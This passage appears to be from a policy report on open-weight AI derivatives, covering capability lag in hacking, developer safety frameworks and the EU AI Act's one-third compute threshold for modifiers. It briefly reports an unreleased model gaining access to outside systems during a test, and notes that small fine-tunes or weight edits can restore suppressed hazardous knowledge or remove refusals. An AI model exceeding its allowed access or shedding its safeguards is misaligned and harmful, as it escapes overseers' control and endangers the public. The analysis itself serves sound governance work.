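| AISI, December 2025 | General | 4 to 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, November 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Open-weight models seem to lag closed models by perhaps two or three months more in hacking than in general ability. This difference is uncertain because the estimates use different tests and models. After testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI concluded in December that the hacking gap had "broadly held" since July. Risk still rises when the gap is steady, because open-weight models keep reaching levels that only closed models had a few months earlier.

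AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar skills become available without safeguards. The published figures are probably a little too long for that purpose, because AISI tested the open-weight models as released and made no special effort to get the most out of them. A derivative trained for hacking could be closer to the closed models than its parent is.

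Kimi K3.1 Pro is a derivative, so the institutes have now tested both a parent model and its derivative. But the published results for the two models come from different simulated networks, so they don't show how much of the change came from the extra training. In the United States, a voluntary White House scheme reviews some closed models for hacking risk. As of August 2026, the scheme did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

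### What the developers' own policies cover

The large American developers have written policies on when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a "High" model as one that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model as one that could open up new routes. Systems that reach High need safeguards. Because the levels depend on what a model can do rather than how much training it has had, a small amount of further training could matter if it raised a model to High or Critical.

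Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* also used capability thresholds. When the company upgraded a model's safeguards, the policy required another capability assessment to check that the model did not need even stronger safeguards. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has been in effect since July. It centres on Risk Reports and has rules for their timing and external review. OpenAI was also preparing a new version of its policy in August 2026, after an unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

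These policies are voluntary and cover a company's own models, so they can't require testing by outsiders who download the weights and train them further. At most, a developer can test likely modifications before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the European market under their own name. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must write technical documentation. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

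The Act leaves open when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) settled on a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original

Many modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computing went into the original. For them the guidelines give fixed thresholds:

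- about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original has systemic risk
- about 3.3 × 10²² operations if it doesn't

These are a third of 10²⁵ and of 10²³, the second being the level above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

A modifier's duties after crossing the threshold depend on the parent model. If the parent is an ordinary model, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new data, and has no duty to test for severe risks. If the parent has systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and carry out the full set of evaluations, including those for severe risks.

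When the original developer does the extra training, the guidelines treat it as part of the same model's lifecycle and never as a new model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore count as the same model as Kimi K3, despite its much higher hacking score. The developer must still test it, because providers of models with systemic risk have to keep assessing them throughout their lifecycle.

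The one-third criterion seems to have remained unchanged through 2026, and the Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

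The office still prefers to settle problems by discussion. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer answers in which the office expects to use its formal powers when talks are not enough. The guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

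### How far below the line is a typical fine-tune?

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at

6 × P × D

operations, where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Suppose that a small company fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of customer emails. That takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁷) = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The lower of the two fixed thresholds is about 70,000 times higher, so the company would have to train on nearly 700 billion tokens to reach it.

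If the company knows how the original was trained, it can use the one-third rule directly. Let d be the number of tokens in the modification and D the number in the original training. The company becomes a provider when

6 × P × d > ⅓ × 6 × P × D

The size of the model cancels out, which leaves d > D/3. For an original trained on 15 trillion tokens, the company would need more than 5 trillion tokens of its own, 500,000 times what it has. The fixed threshold is about seven times stricter in this case, so a modifier who can't find out how much compute was used to train the original may become a provider after less training than one who can.

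### Is computing power the right trigger?

A rule based on the amount of computing used is practical because modifiers can work out before starting whether it applies, without hiring anyone to test for dangerous skills. The rule also treats large and small models alike. The European Commission explains that training on the same data takes more computing when the model is bigger, so a fixed limit would make changes to big models look more significant than they are. Heavy training also usually involves a lot of new data, which is a good reason to ask for new documentation. Most derivatives are harmless, and if every customer-service fine-tune needed a biological risk assessment, small developers would stop publishing their work and the few qualified testers would have no time for riskier models.

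The main objection to compute thresholds is that risk depends on what training changes, and a little training can change a lot. Training on ten harmless examples restored most of the hazardous biology knowledge that one unlearning method had suppressed. Even the long attack in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 2,000 times less training compute than the lower fixed threshold. Some modifications, such as editing the weights to stop a model refusing, use no training. The fixed threshold is also a hundred times higher for models with systemic risk, so a modifier can train the most capable models much further before taking on any duties.

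The guidelines leave room for this in principle, because the underlying test is whthe​r a change is significant, and the amount of computing used is only an indication of that. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that other factors could also make a modifier a provider. But the Commission's FAQ describes the exceptional cases as those above one-third, so a modifier below that threshold has little reason to expect to be treated as a provider.

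Several small modifications can also add up. Orrick points out that the guidelines don't settle whether one company's successive changes count together, and advises companies to keep a running total. The question is harder when different developers modify the model in turn. If four developers each add a tenth of the original model's training compute, the last model has had 40% more training than the first, but perhaps none of the four developers counts as a provider.

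Lowering the threshold would probably not help much against deliberate misuse, because someone who retrains a model to build weapons won't notify the Commission. It would help more with honest makers who restore a dangerous skill by accident, but they would need a cheap test to discover this rather than a full set of legal duties.

### Who is responsible below the line?

Neither the Act nor the guidelines make this clear. Orrick reads them as leaving responsibility with the original provider, even for changes others make, except possibly when the modifier sells the model under its own name. The provider of a closed model could manage this through contracts that require customers to report changes and allow audits. The developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has modified it, and the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the developer anything.

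The Commission justifies new duties for very large modifications partly on the grounds that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will affect systemic risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should allow for them in its own assessment. For an open-weight model with systemic risk, that would mean testing fine-tuned versions before releasing the model. I think the original developer is the most sensible choice to do this testing, because it has the expertise and can still decide not to publish. So far, few developers have reported such tests.

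Licences could in theory fill some of the gap. Kimi K3's licence lets anyone modify the model and pass it on. According to TechInformed, its main conditions apply to large businesses, which may have to sign a separate agreement or display Moonshot's branding. Under the guidelines, a licence with separate commercial terms or limits based on the number of users doesn't count as free and open-source, so the provider loses the exemption from some documentation duties.

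The guidelines allow open licences to include proportionate safety terms, such as a ban on uses that would seriously threaten public safety. A developer could use such terms to forbid fine-tuning for weapons work. This might deter a company with a reputation to protect, but the terms would be much harder to enforce against an anonymous uploader.
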